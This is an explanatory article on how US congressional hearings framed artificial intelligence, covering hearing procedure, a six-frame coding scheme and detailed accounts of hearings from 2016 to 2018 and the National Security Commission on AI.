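# How the framing of US congressional hearings on artificial intelligence changed, 2016 to 2026

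## How congressional hearings work and how their framing is measured

The United States Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and each divides its work among committees that specialise in subjects such as commerce, the courts or the armed forces. A committee hearing is a formal session, normally public, at which invited witnesses give statements and answer members' questions. A Senate subcommittee held the first hearing devoted to artificial intelligence (AI) on 30 November 2016. Committees have held many more since, and lawmakers have described AI as a source of growth, a contest with China, a threat to rights, jobs or children, and a possible catastrophe.

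*Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, divides hearings into four types. Legislative hearings gather information for a bill, sometimes before anyone has introduced one. Oversight hearings review how executive agencies carry out policy, investigative hearings look into alleged wrongdoing, and Senate confirmation hearings examine the president's nominees. The formal purpose of all four is to inform the committee, which does not have to write a bill or take any other action afterward.

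Hearings differ from other kinds of committee meeting. At a markup, committee members debate a bill, vote on amendments and decide whether to send it to the full chamber, and no witness argues for or against it. A roundtable is a looser discussion between members and guests. At a closed briefing, officials or experts inform members in private. A committee can also close a hearing, but a House committee must first vote in open session to do so, on grounds such as national security. Research on framing draws almost entirely on open hearings, because only they leave a public record.

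### Who speaks, and in what order

Witnesses testify only by invitation. Committee staff identify candidates and often interview them. The chair, who belongs to the chamber's majority party, then sends each witness a letter stating the hearing's purpose and subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committees generally try to hear a range of views but may invite only witnesses who share one view. They also choose the order in which witnesses speak, sometimes timing a celebrity's testimony to attract media coverage.

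Under a House rule that goes back to a 1970 law, a committee's minority party members can demand at least one day with witnesses of their own choosing, and the Senate has a similar rule. They rarely do so, because the majority usually invites some of the minority's choices after negotiation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). The House Rules Committee's *Committee Hearings* (2011), a training handout, describes some committees that give the minority a third of the witness slots and others that give it one per panel. On a panel of four, either custom gives the minority about one witness. Even on a day that the minority has demanded, the chair sets the date and can refuse testimony that strays from the announced subject, which the majority writes.

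A House rule requires the chair to announce the subject in an opening statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on the committee, normally gives one too. Witnesses then summarise the written testimony they submitted in advance, and members question them. Each House member has five minutes per witness. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but according to the Congressional Research Service's guide on testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), several committees set one of five minutes. The parties usually take turns, with members speaking by seniority or in order of arrival.

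Members have little time to explore an answer in five minutes, so they come prepared. The 2011 handout, written for Republicans, advised them to know the answers they wanted, to ask a friendly witness which questions to ask, and to set witnesses against one another. It also warned that opponents might accuse a member of being "scripted by lobbyists". A question in a transcript may therefore come from the member, a staff member or an interest group, and a reader can seldom tell which.

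### What a frame is

A frame is a way of describing an issue that emphasises one problem and so favours certain remedies. For example, a senator might describe a chatbot used by millions of teenagers as an American product in a race with Chinese rivals. The problem is then delay, and computing power, electricity and light regulation seem like remedies. If the senator instead describes it as a machine that befriends lonely children, the problem is the company, and age checks and lawsuits seem like remedies. Both descriptions can be true, but they differ in who caused the problem and who should act.

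Six frames cover most of what members and witnesses have told Congress about AI.

| Frame | How the speaker mainly describes AI | Remedies that follow easily |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Growth, discovery, better services | Research money, public data, few new rules |
| Competition | A contest with other countries, above all China | Chips, power supply, export controls |
| Ethics | Bias, privacy, surveillance, deception, civil rights | Disclosure, audits, privacy law |
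| Jobs | Employment, wages, training | Retraining, support for displaced workers |
| Child-safety | Harm to minors, especially from chatbots | Age checks, design duties, liability |
| Catastrophic-risk | Mass harm, such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control | Testing before release, licensing (government permission to build or release a model) |

The right-hand column lists only tendencies. Two senators can both use the competition frame, one to argue that rules slow American firms down and the other to argue that buyers abroad will prefer American products if strict rules make them trustworthy. Counting frames is therefore not the same as counting positions for and against regulation.

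There is some evidence that the choice matters. *How Are Politicians Informed*, a study of hearings by Ban, Park and You, cites earlier research in which witnesses' conflicts over framing affected legislation. Their later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal telling witnesses at a September 2023 hearing on AI that he could tie proposals in his framework for a law to specific comments by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others. Blumenthal was chairing the hearing and thanking his witnesses, so the remark is weak evidence of influence, but it shows how a description could pass from testimony into a bill.

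### Coding a hearing, step by step

Researchers measure frames by content analysis, which means sorting texts into categories by fixed rules and counting or comparing the results. They first decide which hearings belong in the sample, and this step can introduce errors. The online tracker *Hearings* gathers congressional meetings with AI in the title or in the committee's name. Its list of 40 meetings from March 2025 to May 2026 includes seven that qualify only because a subcommittee has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, among them a hearing on the stone slab industry and another on enlarging the Supreme Court. Four more entries are business meetings, one of them on daylight saving time. A title search can also miss relevant hearings, since a hearing on face recognition may not have "artificial intelligence" in its title.

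Next the researcher sorts the witnesses by affiliation, such as company, university, government agency or union. Giving each person one label is convenient but can mislead, because a professor may also sit on a company's board. House rules help a little by requiring witnesses from outside government to disclose related federal grants and contracts, payments from foreign governments, and any role as director or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject.

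The researcher then chooses a unit to code, such as the title, the chair's opening statement or every sentence, and a codebook that defines each frame. Two people code the same sample independently. If they often disagree, the rules are unclear, and the researcher rewrites them before coding the rest.

Raw agreement flatters the coders when one category dominates. Suppose two people sort 100 sentences into "competition" and "other", each puts 80 into competition, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by comparing observed agreement (pₒ) with chance agreement (pₑ):

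κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Many researchers want about 0.8, so these two coders have more work to do.

Three hearing titles illustrate the difficulty of coding frames. For "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" (November 2016), a coder who takes "dawn" as a sign of promise would mark innovation, while a stricter coder would mark nothing because the title states no problem or benefit. "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" (May 2023) names a remedy but no harm. A coder who knows that a subcommittee on privacy held the hearing may be tempted to mark ethics, but that label would come from the committee's name, not the title. Both coders would mark competition for "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation" (May 2025). A computer search for the word "innovation" would also mark the innovation frame, although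 innovation in this title is a means of winning.

On that reading the two coders agree on one title out of three, or two if the first coder resists the temptation in 2023. Titles are too short to be the only measure of framing. The first problem the chair names in the opening statement is a better measure, because every chair gives an opening statement before any witness speaks.

A single sentence can carry two frames. For example, a member might argue that if American chatbots harm children, families will stop trusting them and China will take the market, which combines child safety with competition. If the codebook allows only one label per sentence, the coder has to leave out one of these frames. Allowing two labels keeps both, but the shares of all the frames then add up to more than 100 per cent. Allowing two seems better for AI hearings, where a speaker may combine frames to win over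 colleagues who care about only one of them.

### What researchers have counted

The largest study of witnesses covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. The later book revises these totals to 74,077 and 731,810, for 1961 to 2018. Ban, Park and You took names and affiliations from a commercial database, matched them against about a million organisation names, corrected the results by hand, and sorted witnesses into 18 types. Federal officials made up 25 per cent of witnesses, corporations about 9 per cent, and think tanks and universities together just over 8 per cent. The number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak.

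Their main finding about who is invited to testify is that House committees call proportionally more officials, academics and company representatives when a hearing has no bill attached. Once there is a bill, unions, trade associations and membership groups make up a larger share of witnesses. Their explanation is that chairs want expertise before they have a bill and, once they have one, want to know who will support it. If AI hearings follow this pattern, professors and company representatives should dominate the exploratory years, and unions should appear later.

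When the president's party lacks a House majority, officials' share of witnesses drops by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rises by about two. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science. In the two committees that had relied on it most, the share of witnesses from research bodies then fell by at least 24 per cent relative to other committees. Losing in-house experts left those committees with fewer outside experts as well, though two committees are a thin basis for a general rule.

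Researchers need transcripts to study what the witnesses argued, since none of this records it. In *CoCoHD*, Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024) assembled records of 32,697 hearings from 1997 to January 2024, with transcripts for nearly all of them. They first tested the data on energy, using 1,000 sentences from the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Two of three annotators labelled each sentence as for fossil fuels, against them, neutral or irrelevant, and the third settled conflicts. The researchers trained a language model on these labels and scored each hearing as the number of "for" sentences minus the number "against", divided by all relevant sentences.

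Scores that favoured fossil fuels were associated with higher returns on an energy fund five and six days later, but the link was not statistically significant at seven days, and it came from a subset of hearings that the researchers filtered by market conditions. Because the single scale counts sentences that take both sides as neutral, a hearing full of divided opinions and a hearing with no opinions both score zero. Measuring the share of each frame separately would avoid this problem in AI hearings.

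Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, split 16,130 hearings from 2003 to early 2023 into more than three million speaking turns and paired questions with answers. In a hand-checked sample, 94 per cent of turns were divided correctly, and the software correctly told questions from answers 87 per cent of the time. They then used a trained model to predict the questioner's party from the question alone. It was right 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for always guessing the more common party. When speakers' names were left in the text, accuracy rose to 92 per cent. Researchers who code frames by machine should therefore delete the names first, or the software may learn to recognise speakers rather than their arguments.

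The gap between the parties' language varied by committee. In House Energy and Commerce, the model beat the simple guess by almost ten points. In Senate Commerce, which held the AI hearings of November 2016 and May 2025, it gained less than half a point. Rudra and colleagues suspect that party language differs more where the parties frame issues differently than where they merely fight hard. They did not code frames, so this is a conjecture.

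Neither collection has a separate category for AI, and both end too early to cover the busiest years. Official transcripts appear two months to two years after a hearing, so anyone studying the 2026 hearings has to rely on recordings and written testimony.

Data on the number of AI hearings are even poorer. Stanford University's AI Index for 2021 reported that mentions of AI in the congressional record more than tripled between the 2017 to 2019 Congress and the next one, but that figure is now old and counts mentions, not hearings. For the current Congress, the tracker lists 23 hearings from May 2025 to April 2026 with AI in the title. Four of those titles refer to China or a race, and six of the hearings belong to a House series called "Building an AI-Ready America". The tracker's coverage is partial, so 23 is a minimum and cannot be compared with earlier Congresses.

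No published study found so far codes all AI hearings since 2016. Existing work covers parts of the subject. Examples are Leach's analysis of six Senate hearings and the political scientist Daniel Schiff's count of AI messages by members of Congress. To follow the whole decade, one has to compare selected hearings on the same points: the title, the chair and majority party, the witnesses, the first problem the chair names, the remedies discussed and the concerns nobody raised.

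## The first hearing, November 2016

On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a hearing titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" in the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. Republicans held six seats on the subcommittee and Democrats five. The ranking member was Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, the centre of the American car industry. The subcommittee had no AI bill to consider and wanted a broad overview. Its previous hearing, in July, was on NASA, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's archived web page *Space, Science, and Competitiveness*.

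The hearing took place three weeks after Donald Trump won the election to succeed Barack Obama. On 12 October, Obama's Office of Science and Technology Policy had published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, with 23 recommendations and a companion plan for federally funded research. The Senate Commerce Committee's notice of the hearing, *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), described the report in terms of opportunities, such as using AI for social good and better government. But the report also covered autonomous weapons, which Gizmodo mentioned in a preview the day before the hearing, and warned that automation would hurt low-paid workers most. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best people at all intellectual work, should have little influence on current policy.

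### Whether it was the first

Cruz said at the hearing that it was the first congressional hearing on AI. In a press release, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, his office made the slightly narrower claim that it was the first "focused solely" on the subject. Route Fifty, a news site for state and local officials, reported only that it was "billed as" the first.

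Congress was already discussing automation and driverless cars before any committee took up AI as a subject of its own. In May 2016 the Joint Economic Committee, which has members from both chambers, held a hearing on robots and automation under Senator Dan Coats. Peters was a member of that committee (U.S. Congress, 2016), so he could follow the subject there too. On 16 November, two weeks before Cruz's hearing, Senator Susan Collins chaired a Senate Appropriations Committee session on self-driving cars, *The Automated and Self-Driving Vehicle Revolution* (2016). Both hearings dealt with things that AI would do, but under other titles.

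### Who spoke

The notice listed five witnesses, subject to change: Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond; Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University; Andrew Futreal, a specialist in genomic medicine at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas; Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a small non-profit research company; and Steve Chien, who led an AI group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

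Cruz's press release lists the same five names, probably copied from the notice, but only four people seem to have spoken. The Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories, left Futreal out of its same-day account, *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*. Route Fifty also counted four witnesses, and Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) lists Chien as the last, after Horvitz, Moore and Brockman. Futreal's written statement, *Testimony of Dr. Andy Futreal* (2016), discusses using computing to study the molecular basis of disease, but he almost certainly did not deliver it in person.

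All four speakers built AI systems or led people who did. The mix of academics, a company and a government laboratory fits what Ban, Park and You found about hearings without a bill, though the witnesses' affiliations overlapped. Moore, the academic, had been a vice president at Google, and Horvitz, who spoke for Microsoft, also co-chaired the Partnership on AI, a group that technology companies had formed that year to discuss ethical questions. No union or civil rights group had a witness. No economist testified either, which mattered once senators asked about jobs. Moore wrote in *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2016) that he was not an economist.

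The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, took part only in writing. It sent the committee a statement urging support for "algorithmic transparency" as a way to make AI accountable (EPIC, *Congress to Examine Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). At the time, EPIC was suing the Federal Aviation Administration over drone surveillance.

### Cruz's opening statement

Cruz began with the Industrial Revolution, Henry Ford's assembly line, aviation and the internet, and presented AI as the next disruption of that kind. He listed its benefits, including earlier diagnosis of disease, smoother traffic, self-driving cars and voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, and then cited economic forecasts. The consulting firm Accenture had predicted that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035 and raise labour productivity by up to 40 per cent. Forrester, a market research firm, expected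 investment in AI to rise by more than 300 per cent in 2017.

Cruz does not hint at any difficulty until the thirteenth of the nineteen paragraphs in the published text. He then covers work, privacy and foreign governments in three sentences. He presents the effect on work as a gain, because productivity would bring "new opportunities", and says Congress "will need to consider" privacy. He develops only the third point, that foreign governments want the technology for a competitive advantage. He says the United States leads the field but Chinese internet companies now intend to compete with it head-on, and that ceding the lead to China, Russia or others could damage national security.

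Which problem the chair names first therefore depends on the coding rule. If any mention counts, it is privacy. But Cruz does not say what might go wrong with privacy, whereas he explains how the country could lose its lead and what would follow, so loss of leadership is the better answer. That puts his opening statement in the competition frame, although he devoted far more of it to innovation. He returned to the theme of competition in May 2025 as chair of the full committee.

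The 2016 hearing presented AI as a contest among more countries than later hearings would. Brockman, in *Statement of Greg Brockman*, gave three examples of foreign progress: Chinese teams that had won the top categories of an image-recognition competition, a billion-dollar AI fund in South Korea, and new investment in Canada. Engadget's reporter came away fearing China and India. South Korea and Canada were close allies, so it made much more sense to respond to such a list with more research and more graduates than with export controls.

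### What the witnesses asked of government

The written statements by Moore, Brockman and Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, contain long lists of requests, mostly for money or practical help.

| Witness | Research | Data and measurement | People | Rules and standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz | Public funding, some of it for work joining AI with law, psychology, economics and ethics | Easy access to government datasets, with privacy safeguards | Science and technology training; retraining for people in work | Shared guidelines, perhaps formal industry standards later |
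| Moore | Multi-year awards; prize contests on social problems | An open, machine-readable network of knowledge | Grants to keep the top 100 researchers in universities; fellowships; foreign talent | Regulatory experiments; government purchasing |
| Brockman | Steady or rising funds for basic research | Public contests; official tracking and forecasting of AI progress | Better pay on federal academic grants; recruits from fields such as law and philosophy | Regular talks between officials and laboratories |

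Moore based his case on what he called a "talent war". He estimated that a graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line, so companies were hiring both the graduates and the professors who trained them. If enough professors left, the supply of graduates would run out. His remedy was to start training in school. CRA reported that he wanted a million high-school students trained, with the effort starting in middle school, while Route Fifty reported that he wanted it to start in elementary school.

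Brockman argued that the country should compete on applications and cooperate on basic research. Openness drew foreign researchers to the United States, and companies could publish their discoveries and still profit, because the inventor of a technique usually had the staff and equipment to use it first. His example was DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, which published the methods it had used to master Atari video games but not the details of how it applied them to Google's data centres. The argument depends on the inventor's head start, and Brockman's statement does not address cases where a rival could turn a published idea into a product just as quickly.

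He relied on Jason Furman, Obama's chief economic adviser, for the size of the budget. Furman had pointed to evidence that the best level of spending on basic research was two to four times the actual level. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI work in 2015. Contests were a cheaper way to encourage research. In 2004 the Defense Department's research agency held a contest for driverless cars on a 150-mile desert course, and the best car covered seven miles. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a harder course through city streets.

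Chien argued for public money, telling the senators that space exploration needed AI but that there was "no clear financial motive" for a company to develop it, according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*.

The witnesses mostly treated regulation as something that could help AI spread or hold it back. Moore argued that without new kinds of rules, American innovations would take root abroad, and he wanted the states involved in writing those rules. Horvitz said that nobody had settled who was responsible when an intelligent machine made a mistake. In Engadget's account, this was a worry about delay rather than about people hurt by such machines, since carmakers and insurers might end up in a legal impasse over crashes.

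### Safety and long-term risk

In the section of his statement on safety, security and ethics, Brockman mainly argued that AI developers should design for safety from the start, because the internet's builders had treated security as an afterthought and companies were still suffering hacks as a result. He made a modest proposal that officials should meet laboratories regularly, as the October report had recommended, and tell them which developments the government needed to know about. He also predicted a move from narrow systems, which do one thing well, to general ones that could do many tasks and improvise when stuck, and he wanted the government to measure how capable they were. He wrote nothing about mass harm or loss of human control, although one of OpenAI's two chairs, Elon Musk, had compared building AI to "summoning the demon".

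Horvitz went further, devoting about four of the fourteen pages of his text to challenges, under seven headings that run from jobs to cybersecurity. On safety, he was concerned that systems in cars, operating theatres and weapons might fail because somebody attacked them, because their designers had not considered some action, or because they met situations outside the laboratory that nobody had modelled. He gave one sentence to fears that smart systems might alter their own machinery, and he treated these fears, like his other concerns, as topics for research.

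The methods he listed came from engineering. With verification, a developer proves mathematically that a system will stay within set limits, or checks that it does while it runs. Failsafe design limits the damage when something breaks. When a person and a machine share control, the machine should explain its reasoning and make sure the person understands the situation before handing over. Moore added that traditional verification does not fully fit a system that keeps learning after its developers have tested it. Brockman and Horvitz both cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning. Its first author, Dario Amodei, later became head of the AI company Anthropic.

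Horvitz also described two harms that later hearings would take up at length. The predictive models that courts were using to help decide on bail and release could repeat biases in their data, especially when applied to people unlike those in the data. Systems could also be designed to influence people's beliefs and behaviour without their noticing. Bias came up in the questioning, but the accounts in The Register, CRA and Route Fifty mention no question about manipulation.

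Cruz raised the extreme risks jokingly, asking when Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, would go online and whether Musk's "demon" remark was justified. Horvitz replied that Hollywood exaggerated and that nothing like Skynet was possible with current technology. Moore called existing systems "idiot savants" that could search only the space people had marked out for them. Brockman thought general AI was ten to a hundred years away, a range wide enough to support almost any policy. All of them nevertheless told Cruz that people should start thinking about the dangers now, and Horvitz argued that imagining bad outcomes in detail helped to prevent them. The remedies they offered were research, talks with industry, and teaching ethics to computer scientists.

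### Nelson's questions about work

Bill Nelson of Florida, the senior Democrat on the full committee, challenged the witnesses most sharply. Riley reported the exchange in *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs*, for the online magazine Inverse. Nelson cited Musk's prediction that robots could take so many jobs that people would have to depend on the government for a living. "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" he asked. He was thinking of truck drivers, since Musk's company Tesla was planning self-driving trucks. Peters also wanted to make sure American workers were not left behind.

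Horvitz answered that the country urgently needed to train and retrain its workers. Moore found it interesting that everyone was so worried about a lack of jobs when there was such a shortage of people trained in AI. Nelson objected that the country had just been through an election about lost jobs, and that "maybe truck drivers don't want to be trained to work on a computer".

Neither the replies Riley quotes nor the written statements answer that objection. Horvitz had written that the income gap would widen between people with the right skills and those without, and had asked for studies of where jobs would appear and disappear. Moore had written that workers would not need computer science degrees, and that AI could tailor training to each person. Both answers assume that displaced workers want to retrain and can move to where the new jobs are. Neither statement discusses income support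 for workers who do not retrain or move, or any way of slowing the change. Musk had suggested a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Riley raised the idea in the article but reported no senator or witness proposing it.

Three weeks later, Obama's advisers published a second report, on automation and the economy, in which the White House called for "aggressive policy action" to help the people who lost out. The administration had a month left in office, and later hearings on work took up the question of how to help them.

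### How much room each frame had

The Senate Commerce Committee's official transcript, *The dawn of artificial intelligence*, came out in 2017. The first public accounts came earlier, from reporters and CRA, who differed on what the hearing had been about. Riley wrote that job creation had dominated it. CRA described a recurring theme of innovation and, above all, the case for federal spending on basic research. CRA's members stood to receive some of that money, and Moore sat on its government affairs committee. Neither CRA nor Engadget mentioned Nelson.

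The prepared texts are a more reliable guide. Cruz spent most of his opening on innovation and gave competition as the reason to act. Moore gave more than two of his eleven pages to talent and two short paragraphs to safety, trust, privacy and ethics. Brockman ended by saying that the United States must lead in AI because the strongest economy would eventually be the one that used it most. Horvitz was the most balanced, giving slightly more space to challenges than to opportunities in medicine, transport and other fields. The innovation and competition frames both supported the request for research money, which would serve growth and help the country compete. That may help explain the bipartisan tone that Engadget noticed.

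The innovation frame also included material that would look different in another frame. Moore praised a Carnegie Mellon team that profiled people by voice alone, inferring their appearance, background and surroundings, and had helped the Coast Guard identify hoax callers. He presented this work as an example of AI augmenting human judgement. A witness from EPIC would probably have called it surveillance, and Moore's two paragraphs on safety, trust, privacy and ethics do not mention the voice profiling.

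The child-safety frame was missing. Children appear in the written statements as pupils with personalised lessons and as future programmers. Neither the statements nor the accounts of the questioning mention copyright, biological weapons, faked images of real people, or controls on chip sales. No witness proposed requiring companies to get permission to build or release an AI system. Horvitz came closest to proposing a constraint on developers when he suggested formal industry standards at some later date, provided that they did not "impede innovation".

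## Hearings from 2017 to 2021: rivalry with China, face recognition and deepfakes

In 2016 Cruz spent a few sentences on China and none on discrimination by computer. Over the next five years, committees held entire hearings on each subject. Republicans led both chambers in 2017 and 2018, and Democrats took control of the House in January 2019 and the Senate two years later. Republican chairs talked more about American leadership and Democratic chairs more about bias and deception, but their opening statements overlap a good deal.

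| Date and title | Chair | Witnesses came from | First problem the chair named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2017, "Digital Decision-Making" | Roger Wicker, Republican (Senate Commerce subcommittee) | Two universities, IBM, a software trade group, a technology think tank | Decisions based on unrepresentative data |
| 14 February 2018, "Game Changers", Part I | Will Hurd, Republican (House Oversight subcommittee) | Intel, NVIDIA, a university, a research institute | Rivals seeking dominance in AI |
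| 18 April 2018, "Game Changers", Part III | Will Hurd, Republican | A trade association, OpenAI, the Partnership on AI, Harvard | Faked video of real people |
| 26 June 2018, "With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility" | Barbara Comstock, Republican (two House Science subcommittees) | Congress's audit office, OpenAI, an education charity | Loss of control over machines |
| 26 June 2019, "Societal and Ethical Implications" | Eddie Bernice Johnson, Democrat (House Science Committee) | Two AI ethics groups, OpenAI, a national laboratory | Discrimination in job adverts, policing and sales offers |

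Only in February 2018 did a chair begin with foreign rivals.

### American leadership, 2017 and 2018

In July 2017 China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Five months later Senator Wicker of Mississippi opened a hearing on the commercial uses of AI without mentioning China. According to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), he hoped that responsible design would make the United States a leader. He listed concerns including data that leads to biased decisions, privacy, the effect on workers and human control over the systems. These mattered to him mainly because he thought people had to trust AI before it could raise productivity.

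Brian Schatz of Hawaii, the ranking member, did not mention China either, but he wanted the government to do more. He said it should not buy or use AI that it could not explain, and he planned a bill to create an independent federal commission on AI. He gave two examples of what the commission might study. Employers may not ask applicants about religion or marital status, yet software that mines social media can infer both. Judges may not base a sentence on whether the defendant has relatives in jail, yet such facts feed into the risk scores that some courts use. Schatz also pointed out that companies were gathering training data from websites under a 1986 computer crime law, and that AI could write articles and edit photographs under a 1998 copyright law.

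Hurd, a Texas congressman and former CIA officer, presented AI as a competition between countries. He announced three hearings meant to keep the United States "the world leader" in AI, according to a notice on the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018) series. At the first, on 14 February 2018, he told members that allies and adversaries were pursuing AI "with all they have" because dominance in it was "a guaranteed leg up" in geopolitics and economics.

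His ranking member, Robin Kelly of Illinois, spoke at the same hearing about who builds AI and whom it harms. According to the House Oversight Committee's published record, she said that African Americans and Hispanics held 11 per cent of technology jobs while making up 27 per cent of the population. She argued that a more diverse workforce would notice skewed data sooner. Her main example was software that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica had found in 2016 that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high score.

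The company that made the software replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims could be true. Researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot have equal error rates for both groups and also mean the same chance of reoffending in each. A legislator who wants "unbiased" scores must therefore choose between these two definitions of fairness. Neither Kelly's statement nor her later report with Hurd mentions the choice.

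Charles Isbell, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proposed a remedy that did not depend on the definition. He wanted anyone affected by an algorithm's decision to be able to inspect the training data and get an explanation. A hospital should know, for example, if its software had learned to detect heart attacks mostly in men.

Industry witnesses used foreign competition as an argument against strict rules. Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel told Hurd's subcommittee that heavy regulation would put Americans at a disadvantage while other governments spent heavily on AI, and asked for "a light touch". Cindy Bethel, a roboticist at Mississippi State University, had used nearly the same words to Wicker two months before, and Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association used them in April. Shapiro told members about a Chinese plan to build an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030, and about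 a new French plan.

A second hearing, in March, was about how federal agencies could use AI. By the third, on 18 April, Hurd had more worries to list. According to the House Oversight Committee's record, he began with AI that "can create video clips of people saying things they did not say", went on to cyberattacks and foreign competition, and added bias, privacy, ethics and the future of work. Kelly concentrated on personal data. A month earlier, the public had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users.

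Jack Clark of OpenAI testified in April that AI was moving too fast for existing regulation and that arms control would not work either. He proposed norms, meaning shared expectations about what researchers should publish and which risks they should examine first. He was confident that norms would work because AI researchers had already begun to use them to deal with bias and diversity in their own field. The comparison is weak because social pressure among colleagues does not reach a foreign military or a criminal group, and the report he had just co-written was about malicious users.

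In *Rise of the Machines*, published in September 2018, Hurd and Kelly warned that American leadership in AI was "no longer guaranteed" and recommended above all more federal spending on research. They cited figures for research spending of every kind, which had reached $497 billion in the United States in 2015 and had tripled in China since 2000. They also cited the National Science Board's expectation that China would overtake the United States by the end of 2018. These figures show that China was catching up in science generally, but they do not cover how much either country was spending on AI.

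They then set out four challenges, in this order: jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. They said agencies that used AI for important decisions about people should ensure the algorithms were "accountable and inspectable", an idea from Isbell. But on new rules they pointed to the 1990s, when Congress had mostly left the internet alone. They wanted officials to check whether existing law already covered a risk, and to agree on how to measure safety, before anyone regulated.

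Hurd and Kelly also combined the two frames. They wrote that if Russia or China took the lead in AI, its use in weapons would be less likely to respect humanitarian law. This argument presented American leadership as a way to protect rights, which gave members who cared mainly about rights a reason to vote for the research funding.

### Brockman on AGI, June 2018

Between Hurd's last hearing and his report, two House Science subcommittees held a joint session about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Barbara Comstock of Virginia opened it by quoting Elon Musk's description of AI as a fundamental risk to civilisation and asking whether people might lose control of machines. She told members that AGI was decades away and that the idea sounded "farfetched" (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Her constituents cared more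 about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs.

Tim Persons, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, agreed with her. He did not expect full AGI for decades, "if at all".

Greg Brockman of OpenAI disagreed. In 2016 he had put AGI ten to a hundred years away and written nothing about losing control of it. He now told the subcommittees that AGI, which he defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, might arrive sooner than most people expected. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's finding that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase.

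Brockman explained the scale with a phone battery. A battery that lasts one day would last about 800 years after a 300,000-fold improvement. Five more years at the same pace would bring about 17 more doublings, a further increase of well over 100,000 times, and the battery would last some 100 million years. He expected the trend to hold that long on existing types of hardware. He did not know whether more computing power and modest improvements in algorithms would be enough for AGI, but he could not "confidently rule it out".

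His argument assumed that more computing would lead to more general ability, which he could not prove in 2018. In support, he pointed out that a single technique, the neural network, could learn to recognise speech or images depending on its training data, and that OpenAI had just built a system to play a complex strategy game. He said this technique, run on faster computers, was matching a surprising amount of human capability.

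Brockman called rapid change the core danger of AGI and described three ways that danger could arise. Machines might pursue goals their operators had specified badly, malicious people might take over working systems, or an economy might grow out of control for its own sake. He read out the principles in OpenAI's new charter, which included refusing to join a race that left no time for safety. As in 2016, his main request to Congress was that the government measure progress in AI, but he now added that measurement needed international cooperation so that safety standards could spread.

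That fit poorly with the chairmen's opening statements. Lamar Smith, who chaired the full committee, quoted Vladimir Putin as saying that the leader in AI would rule the world. Smith said that, by some accounts, China was investing $7 billion in AI through 2030 and the Pentagon had spent only $600 million on unclassified AI work in 2016. Randy Weber, who chaired the energy subcommittee, thought that both China and Europe threatened American dominance. Smith wanted the United States to move faster, and he promoted a quantum computing bill that the committee would consider the next day.

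Smith's $7 billion was public investment, while Shapiro's $150 billion was the size of the industry that China hoped to have, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Members who attended both hearings could have taken either one as the measure of the threat.

### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary group of 15 people, gave the fullest statement of the competition frame. Congress created it in the defence policy act of August 2018 to advise Congress and the president on AI and national security. Senior members of congressional committees from both parties chose 12 of the commissioners, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the rest.

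Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. Three of the four people who had spoken at Cruz's hearing in 2016, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore and Steve Chien, became members, as did executives from Amazon and Oracle. Much of what the commission might recommend would bring business to such companies. EPIC, the campaign group that had written to Cruz's committee, sued to open the commission's records and meetings, and won.

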